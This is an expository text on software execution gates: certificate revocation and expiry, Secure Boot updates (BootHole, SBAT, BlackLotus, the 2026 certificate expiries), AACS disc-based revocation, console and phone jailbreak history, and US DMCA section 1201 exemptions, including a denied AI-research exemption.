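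Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), published in 2007, added a clause on "installation information". A company that sells a consumer product containing GPLv3 software must provide whatever an owner needs to install and run a modified version, including any authorization keys. The modified program must not stop working "solely because modification has been made".

This doesn't necessarily oblige the company to hand over its private key, since it can instead let owners add their own keys or turn off the check. In 2012, Canonical planned to replace GRUB, which is under GPLv3, in Ubuntu's Secure Boot design because it feared that if a manufacturer shipped a locked PC with Ubuntu, Canonical might have to reveal its signing key. The FSF replied that the duty would fall on the manufacturer, and Canonical went back to GRUB.

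Locked devices are still common despite the clause, mainly because companies can avoid software that uses it. The Linux kernel, whose creator Linus Torvalds opposed the clause, is still under version 2, so makers of locked phones and televisions can use Linux without having to meet the clause's requirements. For many years Apple shipped Macs with a 2007 version of the command-line program bash, the last before bash adopted GPLv3, and in 2019 it changed the default to a program under a different licence.

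GPLv3 still leaves a company some control over modified software. The company doesn't have to support a modified program, and it may deny the device network access if the modification harms the network or breaks its communication rules. The duty to provide installation information also does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install a modified version, as when the program is in read-only memory.

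The clause applies only to software that comes with a product or is supplied specifically for it as part of the sale. If Google declines to register a GPLv3 app that somebody downloads later, the clause gives the app's author no claim against Google. The product must also be one that people normally use for personal or household purposes, or one meant to be built into a home. The clause would not cover a chip sold only to data centres, even if all the chip's software were under GPLv3.

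## Revocation, expiry and failures that disable good software

A gatekeeper can revoke an approval in three ways, which differ most when the device is offline:

| Method | How it works | What happens on an offline device |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist | The gatekeeper sends devices a list of what to refuse | The device uses its last copy, so it still runs anything revoked since then |
| Online check | The device asks a server whether a certificate is still good | No answer comes, and the device either runs the program anyway or refuses it |
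| Expiry date | The approval ends on a set date unless the gatekeeper renews it | The device refuses the program after that date, if it checks dates and its clock is right |

A gate "fails open" if it runs a program when it can't complete a check, and "fails closed" if it refuses. Failing open suits a laptop that is often offline, but it also lets anyone who can cut the connection avoid the check. Failing closed prevents this, but it makes every good program depend on the server.

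An expiry date takes effect without any message reaching the device, which is why some proposals for AI chips rely on expiring rules. But expiry ends good approvals along with bad ones, so somebody has to remember to renew the good ones.

### How revocation worked on Windows

Certificate authorities (CAs) publish lists of revoked certificates and run servers for online checks. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how well this worked for Windows programs in 2017.

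Industry rules gave a CA seven days to revoke a certificate after learning that it had been used to sign malware. The researchers found an average delay of 171 days, counting from the day antivirus companies first detected the malware. The median was 38 days, because a few very slow cases, the longest over four years, raised the average. Some CAs may not have known about the malware for much of that time, but the figures also leave out certificates that were never revoked.

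To estimate how many abused certificates were still unrevoked, the team borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. If one source knows of $n_1$ abused certificates, a second knows of $n_2$, and $p$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{p}$$

If one source has 100 certificates, another has 80, and 20 are in both, then the second source contains a fifth of the first one's certificates. It presumably contains about a fifth of all certificates too, which makes the total about 400. Weekly estimates based on data from the security company Symantec and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal ranged from 1,004 to 1,786, on average 2.74 times the number found in at least one of the two sources. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

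A certificate authority (CA) that revokes a certificate must also choose the date from which the revocation applies. Programs with a trusted timestamp from before that date remain valid. Suppose a thief steals a company's key in June, then signs and timestamps malware the same week. If the CA dates the revocation from August, the malware remains valid. If the CA dates the revocation from the day it issued the certificate, the malware stops working, but so does everything the company signed with that certificate.

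CAs chose a later date in 83% of revocations. Among 891 such cases that the researchers could check, 45 had a date that was too late, and 250 pieces of malware remained valid as a result. (The paper's own summary gives 62 certificates and 402 pieces of malware.)

Devices also had trouble getting revocation information. The team found 788 certificates with no address for either a revocation list or an online check, and 13 revocation lists that were never reachable during the study. The rules told software to treat a program as unsigned if it couldn't check for revocation. Windows generally accepted the signature instead, so malware with a revoked certificate could run without a warning.

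More recent data suggest that the problem with dates persists. Zhao and colleagues found that 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates (24%) had revocation dates that were too late. They also describe "ghost certificates", which criminals have abused but the CA can no longer revoke. A CA has to sign its revocation notices, and on Windows it is supposed to do so with the same intermediate certificate that issued the bad one. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the CA may have to destroy the private key it needs to sign the notice. One major CA confirmed to the researchers that it had been unable to revoke an abused certificate because the intermediate certificate had expired.

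Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for being "ghosts", certificates that nobody can revoke any longer. Most met them because the issuer's certificate had expired. If malware signed with a ghost certificate has a timestamp, its signature can remain valid indefinitely.

### BootHole and the limits of a denylist

The denylist in a PC's firmware needs no server but has very little space. In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the Linux boot loader GRUB. Eclypsium's *There's a Hole in the Boot* reports that almost every signed version of GRUB had the flaw. Malware could exploit it to take control of a PC before the operating system started, even if the PC ran only Windows.

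Revoking the certificates Microsoft uses to sign boot programs would have blocked the flawed versions of GRUB, but also a huge number of good programs and the firmware on plug-in components. So the denylist had to identify the bad files much more precisely. Many Linux distributions had signed their own copies of GRUB, often in several versions, and the final update contained 3 certificates and 150 hashes.

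According to shim's *SBAT.md*, a design document, this one update took up 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available. With earlier entries included, the denylist could reach almost 15 kB, leaving room for only one more update of that size. According to a developer's estimate in iPXE's *sbat.h*, part of a program for booting over a network, the denylist has room for only "a single-digit number of revocation events" in total. Ubuntu's *GRUB2 Secure Boot Bypass 2021* (2021) warns that filling the storage completely would make machines unbootable.

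The update also blocked software that people might still need. A notice published by Openwall (2020) warned that PCs with the new denylist would refuse old Linux kernels and installation media, presumably including many people's rescue discs. Every organisation involved spent many months coordinating all this.

### Generation numbers and the August 2024 update

Microsoft and the Linux developers responded with a more compact method called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each boot program carries the name of its component and a generation number, both protected by the signature. The PC stores the lowest number it will accept for each component.

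Suppose current copies of GRUB have generation number 3 when somebody finds a serious flaw. Every distribution fixes its copy and raises the number to 4. PCs then receive a new minimum of 4 and refuse all older copies, whoever made them. This is rollback protection for a component that dozens of organisations build separately. The new minimum takes up no extra space because it replaces the old one.

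A second number, which like the first never goes down, applies to one organisation's product. If one company botches its repair, it can release another version and raise only its own number, so nobody else has to publish a new GRUB.

The developers put the check in shim because changing the firmware on existing PCs would have taken years, so versions of shim with a flaw in the code that runs before the check still have to go on the old denylist.

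The design document also recommends raising the minimum generation number above the last version released of any product whose support has ended, because its maker no longer fixes flaws. This is reasonable for security, but it could stop a system that an owner still relies on from starting, even though nobody has found a flaw in it. The owner would have to replace the system or turn off Secure Boot.

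In August 2024 Microsoft distributed a new SBAT minimum through Windows Update. Microsoft (2024) had promised that the change would not apply to PCs with both Windows and Linux installed, though it warned that older Linux installation images might not boot. But Microsoft's method for detecting these dual-boot PCs often failed. Owners of the PCs it missed got an error message including the words "Something has gone seriously wrong" when they tried to start Linux.

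heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux* (2025) reports that Microsoft published instructions for restoring affected PCs and left the change out of its September updates. The full fix came in May 2025, nine months after the problem began. SBAT had largely solved the storage problem, but Microsoft still needed to know what each PC depended on, and for many of them it didn't.

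### Why Microsoft delayed the BlackLotus revocation

Microsoft faced a harder decision over BlackLotus, malware that could get past Secure Boot and start before Windows. This time the flawed programs were old copies of Windows's own boot manager, with valid Microsoft signatures. Microsoft released protections in May 2023 but left them off by default. *Additional guidance for devices using Secure Boot to address CVE-2023-24932* (2023) explains that Microsoft would introduce them in phases because owners had to prepare their devices before applying the revocations.

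The full remedy puts on the denylist the 2011 certificate behind every older Windows boot manager. The order of the steps matters:

1. Add Microsoft's replacement certificate from 2023 to the PC's allowlist.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate.
3. Add the old certificate to the denylist.

A PC that goes through step 3 before step 2 won't start Windows. Even a PC that follows the right order will then refuse older recovery discs and USB sticks. Offices that start their PCs over a network have a worse problem, because Microsoft says they can't update the server's boot program until every PC it serves trusts the new certificate.

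Some firmware also handles such changes badly. Microsoft says it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware, and asks organisations to try the changes on at least one device of each type they use.

The delay left PCs open to known malware even though a remedy existed, but it was probably the right choice for most people. An attacker needed administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus, whereas a faulty revocation could have disabled huge numbers of PCs that nobody had attacked.

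### The certificates that expired in 2026

Three of Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates reached their expiry dates in 2026. News reports disagree about some of the dates, but those in the certificates themselves, which Debian reproduces for two of the three, match the table published by Microsoft (2025):

| Certificate | What Microsoft used it for | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Approving changes to the allowlist and denylist | June 24, 2026 |
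| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011 | Signing shim, other outside boot programs and firmware on plug-in components | June 27, 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | Signing the Windows boot loader | October 19, 2026 |

Existing PCs kept booting because the firmware doesn't check expiry dates when it validates a signature, as Canonical's *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* explains. Under the Secure Boot specification, firmware should ignore those dates. Lukoshko confirmed in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired*, written after the two June expiry dates, that everything already signed remained valid. The October expiry date made no difference either, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*.

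Since June, Microsoft has signed third-party boot programs and revocations only with its 2023 keys. A PC without the new key exchange key can't verify a new denylist, so it keeps its old one. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that such a PC still starts and gets ordinary Windows updates, but no longer gets revocations or repairs to its boot software. If somebody finds a flaw in an old boot loader next year, the PC will still accept that boot loader.

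On June 9, about two weeks before the first certificate expired, Microsoft revoked a group of old shims that could be used to bypass Secure Boot, according to CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the security company ESET had found 11 of them, long forgotten but still trusted. Had ESET found them a few months later, the revocation would not have reached any PC without the new keys.

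Most Windows PCs should receive the new keys automatically, but for many older ones the manufacturer has to approve a new key exchange key with its platform key. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the model. Red Hat adds that some platforms, including ones from HP and Fujitsu, block separate updates to the allowlist because earlier attempts stopped machines from booting. These platforms need new firmware before the allowlist can be updated.

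Canonical had an unusual version of this problem with its virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). It had deliberately discarded the private half of their platform key, which protected the key from theft but also meant that nobody could approve a new key exchange key. Because Canonical supplied the virtual firmware, it could solve the problem by changing the firmware to add the new keys at the next restart. The owner of a physical device whose maker had discarded the key might not have that option.

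Debian's developers blame some of the trouble on Microsoft's delay in replacing its certificate. A common rule of thumb is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life. Microsoft's 15-year certificate dated from June 2011, so that would have been the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and didn't sign other developers' boot programs with them until October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired. Some new PCs already ship with only the new certificates and block older software.

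The next expiry will have a more direct effect. Windows Update uses certificates to confirm that a PC has reached a genuine Microsoft server, and a set of these will expire on May 17 and June 19, 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026) reports that PCs with outdated certificates will no longer get security updates.

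### Three accidental outages and a deliberate one

Where devices do enforce expiry dates or depend on online checks, a mistake by the gatekeeper can stop good software everywhere at once:

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, March 2018 | A certificate expired, and a file signed with it had no timestamp | About a day | Owners downloaded a patch |
| Firefox add-ons, May 2019 | An intermediate certificate expired | Under 12 hours until the first fix, but days for some users | Mozilla issued a replacement certificate |
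| Mac apps, November 2020 | Apple's server for online checks became very slow | Part of a day | Apple corrected its servers |

Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because their PC software wouldn't start. That software also installed its own updates, so Oculus couldn't repair it automatically. Owners had to download the patch from the company's website, and Oculus offered affected owners $15 in store credit.

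Mozilla later explained that its signing team had known about the expiry date but wrongly believed that Firefox ignored it. The replacement certificate had the same name and key as the old one, so the existing signatures became valid again and Mozilla did not have to re-sign thousands of add-ons. Mozilla first sent the new certificate through a system meant for browser experiments. People who had turned that system off for privacy had to wait for a new version of Firefox.

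The outage also disabled NoScript in Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity. NoScript blocks potentially dangerous code on web pages, so the signature check removed a protection from people who might be in danger without it. The Tor Project told users how to switch off the check until the repair arrived. The standard release of Firefox did not have this option.

Apple designed the Mac's online check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection skipped the check and opened the app. On November 12, 2020, Macs could reach Apple's server, but it was slow to answer, and some apps took minutes to open while Macs waited. Disconnecting from the internet solved the problem because Macs then skipped the check.

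On January 30, 2019, Apple revoked the enterprise certificate that Facebook used to sign apps for its own staff. Facebook had also used the certificate to distribute a "research" app to members of the public, some of them teenagers, whom it paid to let it monitor their phone use. Apple's rules forbade this. The revocation stopped the research app, but also every other iPhone app that Facebook had signed with the certificate, including test versions of its products and tools that employees used at work. For employees, the effect was much like an accidental outage. Apple restored Facebook's access the next day. The public versions of Facebook and Instagram kept working throughout because they were distributed through the App Store.

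Facebook had broken a clear rule, and the app seriously intruded on privacy. Still, Apple could disable a rival's internal software in an afternoon without approval from a court or anyone else. Because that software shared a certificate with the offending app, the penalty was much broader than the offence.

### Choosing between open and closed

Failing open does harm, as Kim and colleagues' findings show, and the outages show that failing closed does too. Which is worse depends partly on whom the gate is meant to stop. A PC's owner usually wants revocations to work, so failing open mainly helps malware that can interfere with the connection. If the gate is meant to restrict the owner, failing open makes revocation nearly voluntary, because the owner can disconnect the device.

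A gate can also fail closed after a delay. Suppose a device needs a permission that lasts 30 days and renews it when 15 days remain. If the gatekeeper's servers break down, every device keeps working for at least 15 days, but an offline device may run a revoked program for up to 30 days. If the permission lasts only 24 hours and the device renews it after 12, a revocation takes effect within a day, but a breakdown as long as the Oculus outage would stop every device.

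A grace period doesn't help if the gatekeeper forgets when its own certificate expires. The expiry dates that Oculus and Mozilla missed had been in their certificates from the beginning, and either company could have discovered the problem by using a test computer with its clock set a month ahead.

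## Copy protection bodies, jailbreaking and the law

Film studios needed copy protection that would work even against a player's owner, on players that might never go online. For Blu-ray discs, they used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which delivers its revocations on the discs themselves. AACS encrypts the film rather than stopping a program, so it isn't quite an execution gate. But a player can't decrypt the film without keys from a consortium, which has to admit manufacturers, guard the keys, revoke players and deal with objections.

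### Eight companies and a licence

The consortium, AACS LA (for "Licensing Administrator"), had eight founders: IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros. They began licensing the system in February 2006, according to AACS LA's *Next Generation Content Protection Specification* (2006). The studios wanted strong copy protection and the electronics companies wanted cheap players, so each side had some reason to restrain the other, but nobody represented disc buyers.

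A company that wants to make players signs an "adopter" agreement. AACS LA's *Adopter Agreement* (2022) defines an adopter to include the company's affiliates, so the duties extend beyond the subsidiary that signs. Studios sign a different contract, AACS LA's *AACS Content Participant Agreement* (2021), which describes the system's keys as available only under licence, from AACS LA or at its direction. The rules also contain an allowlist of digital outputs, so AACS LA helps decide which of a player's sockets may carry the film.

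Licences of this kind usually contain two sets of rules. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules* for PlayReady, a similar system, distinguishes compliance rules, which specify what a product must do with the content, from robustness rules, which specify how strongly it must protect each secret. A player could follow every compliance rule and still fail the robustness rules because its keys were too easy to extract.

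One AACS clause, reproduced in the contract database Law Insider, covers uncompressed video crossing a circuit that the device's owner can reach. The manufacturer must either lower the resolution or make the video reasonably secure against interception. AACS LA says in a note that it will extend the rule to all decrypted video when it judges this commercially reasonable. Manufacturers therefore sign knowing that the rule will get stricter when AACS LA decides.

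Manufacturers largely vouched for their own ordinary Blu-ray products. The newer version for Ultra HD discs requires testing by an authorized certification body and a two-step consultation on robustness, according to AACS LA's *License AACS*.

If a certification body passes a player by mistake, a clause also reproduced by Law Insider lets the manufacturer keep limited "safe harbor" protection for units sold before it learns of the error. The protection also covers units sold while the manufacturer retests the product, if it takes reasonable steps to fix the fault.

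AACS LA can also pressure a manufacturer through patents. The founders promise not to enforce certain patents against a manufacturer whose product breaks the compliance rules. But Law Insider's *Limited Non Assertion by Licensors Against Adopter* shows that they can suspend the promise in some circumstances, and it ends if AACS LA terminates the agreement for cause. Without it, a manufacturer could face patent suits from several of the largest companies in its industry.

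AACS LA can revoke keys only if they have turned up in more than one device, somebody has stolen or published them, or a court has ordered it. It notifies the manufacturer, which can object and take the dispute to arbitration. Manufacturers are much better off than developers are with most app stores, because somebody other than the gatekeeper decides the dispute. But only companies that signed the licence can use this procedure, so a person whose player stops working has to complain to the manufacturer.

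### How a disc leaves out a player

A Blu-ray player may go ten years without an internet connection. Lotspiech, one of the inventors of the revocation method that AACS uses, calls such a device a stateless receiver. It can't keep a record of past messages, so it has to work from what the factory installed and the disc in the tray.

The obvious method would be to give every player its own key and put a separately encrypted copy of the disc's key on the disc for each player that is still approved. With a billion players and 16 bytes per copy, the copies would take up 16 gigabytes of a 25-gigabyte disc.

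Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2001), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, found a way to make the space depend on the number of revoked players instead. Their method treats all the players as the leaves of a binary tree, in which each branch splits in two until it reaches single players. A group consists of all the players under one branch except those under a smaller branch within it. Each group has a key, and a player can work out the key of every group it belongs to. The disc's maker divides the players that haven't been revoked into these groups and encrypts the disc's key once for each group.

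Take eight players and suppose that numbers 1 and 3 have to go:

1. Player 2 is everyone in the pair 1–2 except player 1.
2. Player 4 is everyone in the pair 3–4 except player 3.
3. Players 5 to 8 are everyone in the tree except the branch 1–4.

Three encrypted copies are enough, and neither revoked player can open any of them.

The general limit follows from repeating this. Pick two revoked players whose common branch contains no other revoked player. At most two groups cover the good players under that branch. From then on, treat the whole branch as a single revoked player. With $r$ revoked players, this happens $r-1$ times, after which one revoked branch remains, and at most one more group covers everybody outside it. So the number of encrypted copies is at most

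$$2(r-1) + 1 = 2r - 1$$

Excluding 1,000 players takes at most 1,999 copies, however many players exist. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 32 kB. That would fill the space a PC's firmware typically has for its denylist, but it is a tiny fraction of a disc's capacity.

The cost falls on the players, which have to store more keys. With $N$ players, each one stores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\log_2 N)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N + 1$$

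keys. For about a billion players ($N = 2^{30}$) that makes 466, or roughly 7.5 kB. Its use in AACS made this the most popular method of its kind, according to Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*.

To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new block of encrypted keys that excludes it, and factories put the block on new discs. The revoked player can still play old discs but not the new ones. Keeping the player offline doesn't help its owner, because the new discs carry the revocation. A gatekeeper that relies on online checks has to choose whether a device that can't connect keeps working (failing open) or stops (failing closed). Putting the revocation on discs avoids that choice, but only as long as people keep buying new ones.

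### What revocation can't undo

In February 2007, hobbyists on an internet forum published a key that unlocked every AACS disc then on sale, both Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD. AACS LA could keep that key from working on future discs, but it couldn't alter discs already sold. Anyone with the key and the right software could make unencrypted copies of those films, which AACS LA couldn't restrict with a later update.

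Revocation also affected people who had done nothing wrong. The leaks involved software players for PCs, and many customers of these players relied on the same keys. Corel, which owned one of the players, WinDVD, told customers to install an update or lose the ability to play protected discs.

AACS LA's lawyers then sent letters demanding that websites remove the key. The news site Digg complied on May 1 by deleting posts that contained it, but users reposted the key so many times that Digg stopped deleting them the same day. The key was short enough that people also printed it on T-shirts.

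New discs with a replacement key reached shops later that month, but somebody had broken the new protection about a week earlier. The revocation method had worked as designed in both cases, but it had to be repeated each time somebody extracted a key from another player, and each repetition protected only discs released afterwards.

A leak in September 2010 did more damage, putting the secret master key for High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) on the internet. HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a television. Digital Content Protection, the Intel subsidiary that licenses it, gave each device its own keys, all derived from the master key. Intel confirmed that the leaked key was genuine.

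HDCP also had a denylist, but a denylist can only block known devices. Anyone with the master key could create new device keys that other equipment would accept as real. Revoking one set was pointless because that person could easily make another. Intel also couldn't replace the master key without cutting off millions of televisions and players that depended on it.

Intel responded that it would use legal remedies against anyone who used the key to build a circumvention device. A later version of HDCP uses different cryptography, and the system is still licensed. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) has a separate definition for products that let the owner install software.

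### How long the protections lasted

Unlike disc players, phones and consoles have execution gates, and their owners have been trying to get past them for more than twenty years. The table gives the time from each product's launch until someone publicly showed that it could run unapproved code. These times are approximate because people disagree about what counts as a break, and someone may have broken a product earlier without disclosing it.

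| Product | Launch | First public break | Time protected | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Early 2007 | Just over a year | Updates, and large-scale bans from online play |
| Nintendo Wii | November 2006 | February 2008 | 15 months | Repeated updates |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | Almost 4 years | Removed Linux support, updates, a lawsuit |
| iPhone | June 2007 | Summer 2007 | Weeks | Updates, with a block on returning to older versions |
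| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Around the end of 2015 | About 2 years | Updates |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | Updates could not repair the original model |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Changed the chip in new units, lawsuits |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | About 2 years | Updates |

The typical console lasted a year or two before someone broke its protection. A break usually worked on only some versions of the software or hardware, so it rarely opened every unit. The maker could fix a software flaw for anyone who installed the update. Nintendo could fix the Switch's flaw only in units it hadn't sold yet, because the flaw was in the chip.

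The Xbox One is the main exception. A partial break in 2024 reached one section of the system but not its games, and Microsoft closed it with an update. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that let the original 2013 model run unsigned code at every level. Microsoft can't fix those consoles because the flaw is in the hardware. By the time of his presentation, Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years, so the protection had lasted longer than Microsoft commercially needed it to.

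Good engineering explains much of this, but Microsoft also gave people less reason to attack the console. From 2016, anyone could pay about $20 for a developer account and switch an ordinary Xbox One into a mode that ran their own programs but gave no access to the protections on commercial games. Hobbyists could therefore write games or run emulators without hacking the console.

A group of console hackers called fail0verflow made the same argument about the PlayStation 3 in December 2010. They said the people with the skill to break a console mostly want to run their own software, and that pirates then use their work. The PlayStation 3 originally let its owners run Linux, and its protection lasted longer than those of its rivals. The two longest-lived protections in the table are on the two consoles that offered owners an official way to run their own code. This supports their argument,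 but eight products are too few to establish it. The Xbox One also sold worse than the PlayStation 4, and many of its games were available on PCs, so there was less to gain from breaking it.

The iPhone's protection has gone from one of the weakest to one of the strongest. The first jailbreak took just weeks, but by 2026 jailbreaking worked only on some older models. Some people may still know of flaws that let them into a new iPhone. Companies that resell such flaws to governments have advertised prices of $2 million, so a researcher who finds one has a good reason not to publish it for free.

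### Linux on the PlayStation 3

When the PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, its menu included an option to install another operating system. Sony promoted this option, and some buyers relied on it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory bought more than 1,700 of the consoles and linked them into a supercomputer, because the chips were good at calculation and the consoles were cheap.

In 2009 Sony left the option to install Linux out of a new, slimmer PlayStation 3. In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced that he had used Linux to partly break the older model's security. Sony responded with an update on April 1 that removed Linux from the consoles people already owned, citing security concerns.

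Sony said the update was voluntary, but owners who refused it lost access to Sony's online network, and so to online play, and couldn't use new games or films that required the latest software. Those who accepted it lost Linux and whatever they had stored there. Both groups had paid for a console with all of these features. The Air Force could leave its machines offline, but it would have trouble finding replacements when they broke.

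The update failed to keep the console closed, if that was its aim. A commercial jailbreaking device was on sale by August, and in December fail0verflow demonstrated a far deeper break. Hotz published one of the console's most important keys in January 2011. The fail0verflow group said it had started work because Sony removed Linux, but the commercial device looks more like a product for pirates and might have appeared anyway.

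Sony sued Hotz that month, partly under the law against circumvention. They settled in the spring, after Hotz agreed to a permanent court order barring him from tampering with Sony's products.

Owners sued Sony too. Sony argued that its licence terms allowed it to change the console's software even if this removed features. A judge dismissed the case in 2011, but an appeals court revived part of it in 2014. The first proposed settlement offered $55 to people who had used Linux and $9 to others. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected it, then approved a revised version in 2018. Sony put $3.75 million into a fund that also covered the lawyers' fees, and admitted no wrongdoing.

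The settlement covered around ten million consoles, so Sony paid less than 40 cents for each. It paid eight years after the update, and no owner got Linux back. A gatekeeper could reasonably conclude that removing a feature after sale costs very little. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Sony had the right to remove Linux.

### The law against circumvention

Intel's threat and Sony's lawsuit both relied on section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section generally forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, according to the US Copyright Office's summary. Congress was thinking mainly of films and music. But the software in a phone, a tractor or a hospital scanner is also a copyrighted work, so a lock on that software gets the same legal protection, even if the device's owner doesn't want to copy anything.

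The law includes some permanent exemptions, and a procedure for adding temporary ones every three years:

1. Anybody can petition the Copyright Office to renew an exemption or create one.
2. If nobody seriously opposes a renewal, the Office puts it on a fast track.
3. New requests and disputed renewals go through three rounds of written comments and then public hearings.
4. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation.
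5. The Librarian of Congress decides.

Each exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it. Petitioners range from repair companies to individuals such as Michael Weinberg, a law centre director who asks each time for permission to use other companies' materials in a 3D printer. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that nobody opposed his latest request.

The law firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* points out that the law treats trafficking in circumvention tools separately, and that the exemptions granted every three years don't cover it. An owner may be allowed to jailbreak a phone while the person who distributes the program for doing it risks a lawsuit. Commercial sellers can also go to prison. Gary Bowser, who helped sell devices for running pirated games on the Switch and other consoles, received a 40-month sentence.

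The law can also discourage research. In 2001 the cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that HDCP had a serious weakness but declined to publish the details for fear of liability under the Act. The HDCP master key still leaked in 2010.

### Phone jailbreaking since 2010

The Librarian first exempted phone jailbreaking in July 2010, at EFF's request. Apple had opposed the exemption and warned that people with jailbroken phones might be able to attack mobile phone towers. The Register concluded that changing a phone's software so it could run independent programs was probably fair use, and that the harm Apple feared had little to do with its copyright.

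The exemption then grew unevenly. In 2012 the Librarian renewed it for phones but refused to extend it to tablets, because the proposed definition was too vague, or to games consoles, because of piracy. The Librarian added tablets and smart televisions in 2015, voice assistants in 2018, and routers in 2021. iPad owners therefore went about five years without an exemption that iPhone owners had, though the two devices ran much the same software.

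Since 2006, a related exemption had allowed people to "unlock" a phone so that it would work with another network. The Librarian's 2012 decision let it lapse for phones bought after January 26, 2013. A White House petition against the change collected more than 100,000 signatures. Congress restored the exemption in 2014, but few other groups of petitioners could count on Congress to step in.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemptions now up for renewal, which still include jailbreaking phones, televisions, voice assistants and routers. Jailbreaking consoles is covered only when necessary to preserve old games.

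An exemption removes a legal risk, but it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to cooperate. Apple still fixes the flaws that jailbreaks depend on, which it must do to keep criminals out. So although Americans are allowed to jailbreak a new iPhone, they probably have no way to do it.

### A request from AI researchers

In the 2024 round, the Office considered an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Security research already had an exemption, but it didn't clearly cover testing whether a model gave biased answers. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents the security industry, and a group of academics argued for an exemption "not limited to security or safety", according to the council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

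The process took over a year. Petitions were due in the summer of 2023, and comments ran from December to March. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024) records the three days of hearings in April 2024. Supporters met with the Office again in August. In October the Librarian refused the exemption, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

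According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, one reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 was significantly deterring this research. The researchers' main difficulty was that AI companies could suspend their accounts for breaking the terms of use, and an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have prevented that.

Some supporters were still pleased. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news", because the Office also said that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves. If typing unusual questions into a chatbot isn't circumvention, nobody needs an exemption to do it. The reasoning is less helpful to a researcher who wants to test a hardware lock, because the test involves trying to get past an access control. That researcher would have to rely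 on the existing exemption for security research, which also expires every three years.

### The proceeding now under way

The tenth round began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office received 43 renewal petitions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

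The exception is medical device repair. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, describes how it lost its place on the fast track. Eight petitioners, including the repair company iFixit, asked for renewal. Philips, the medical device association AdvaMed and a group of entertainment associations opposed it. AdvaMed submitted sworn statements from executives and argued that manufacturers license their servicing software separately from the programs that operate a device. The Office decided that this evidence might cast doubt on its existing record.

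On September 1, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the industry's challenge to the same exemption. Eight weeks later, in awkward timing for hospitals, the exemption's supporters learned that they would have to prove their case again. The repair company Trimedx told the Office about one device that it couldn't fix without software keys, which left a choice between paying the manufacturer's prices and having a device that didn't work.

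The existing exemption stays in force until October 2027, and the Office may still recommend renewing it. But every renewal gives a well-funded opponent another chance to object, while the petitioners, some of them very small, have to petition again each time. The Office set aside one of the eight medical petitions because it was only two sentences long. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) describes applying again to renew every exemption the group had helped win, on subjects from televisions to medical devices.

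The Office has sorted the disputed renewal and the new requests into ten classes. One request would let owners jailbreak a smart television to remove software that monitors what they watch. Others would let people copy discs they own. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that one petitioner wants to replace digital copies that came with Blu-ray discs and disappeared when the streaming service Funimation closed in 2024. The Register has repeatedly refused to recommend similar requests. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, with hearings in the spring.

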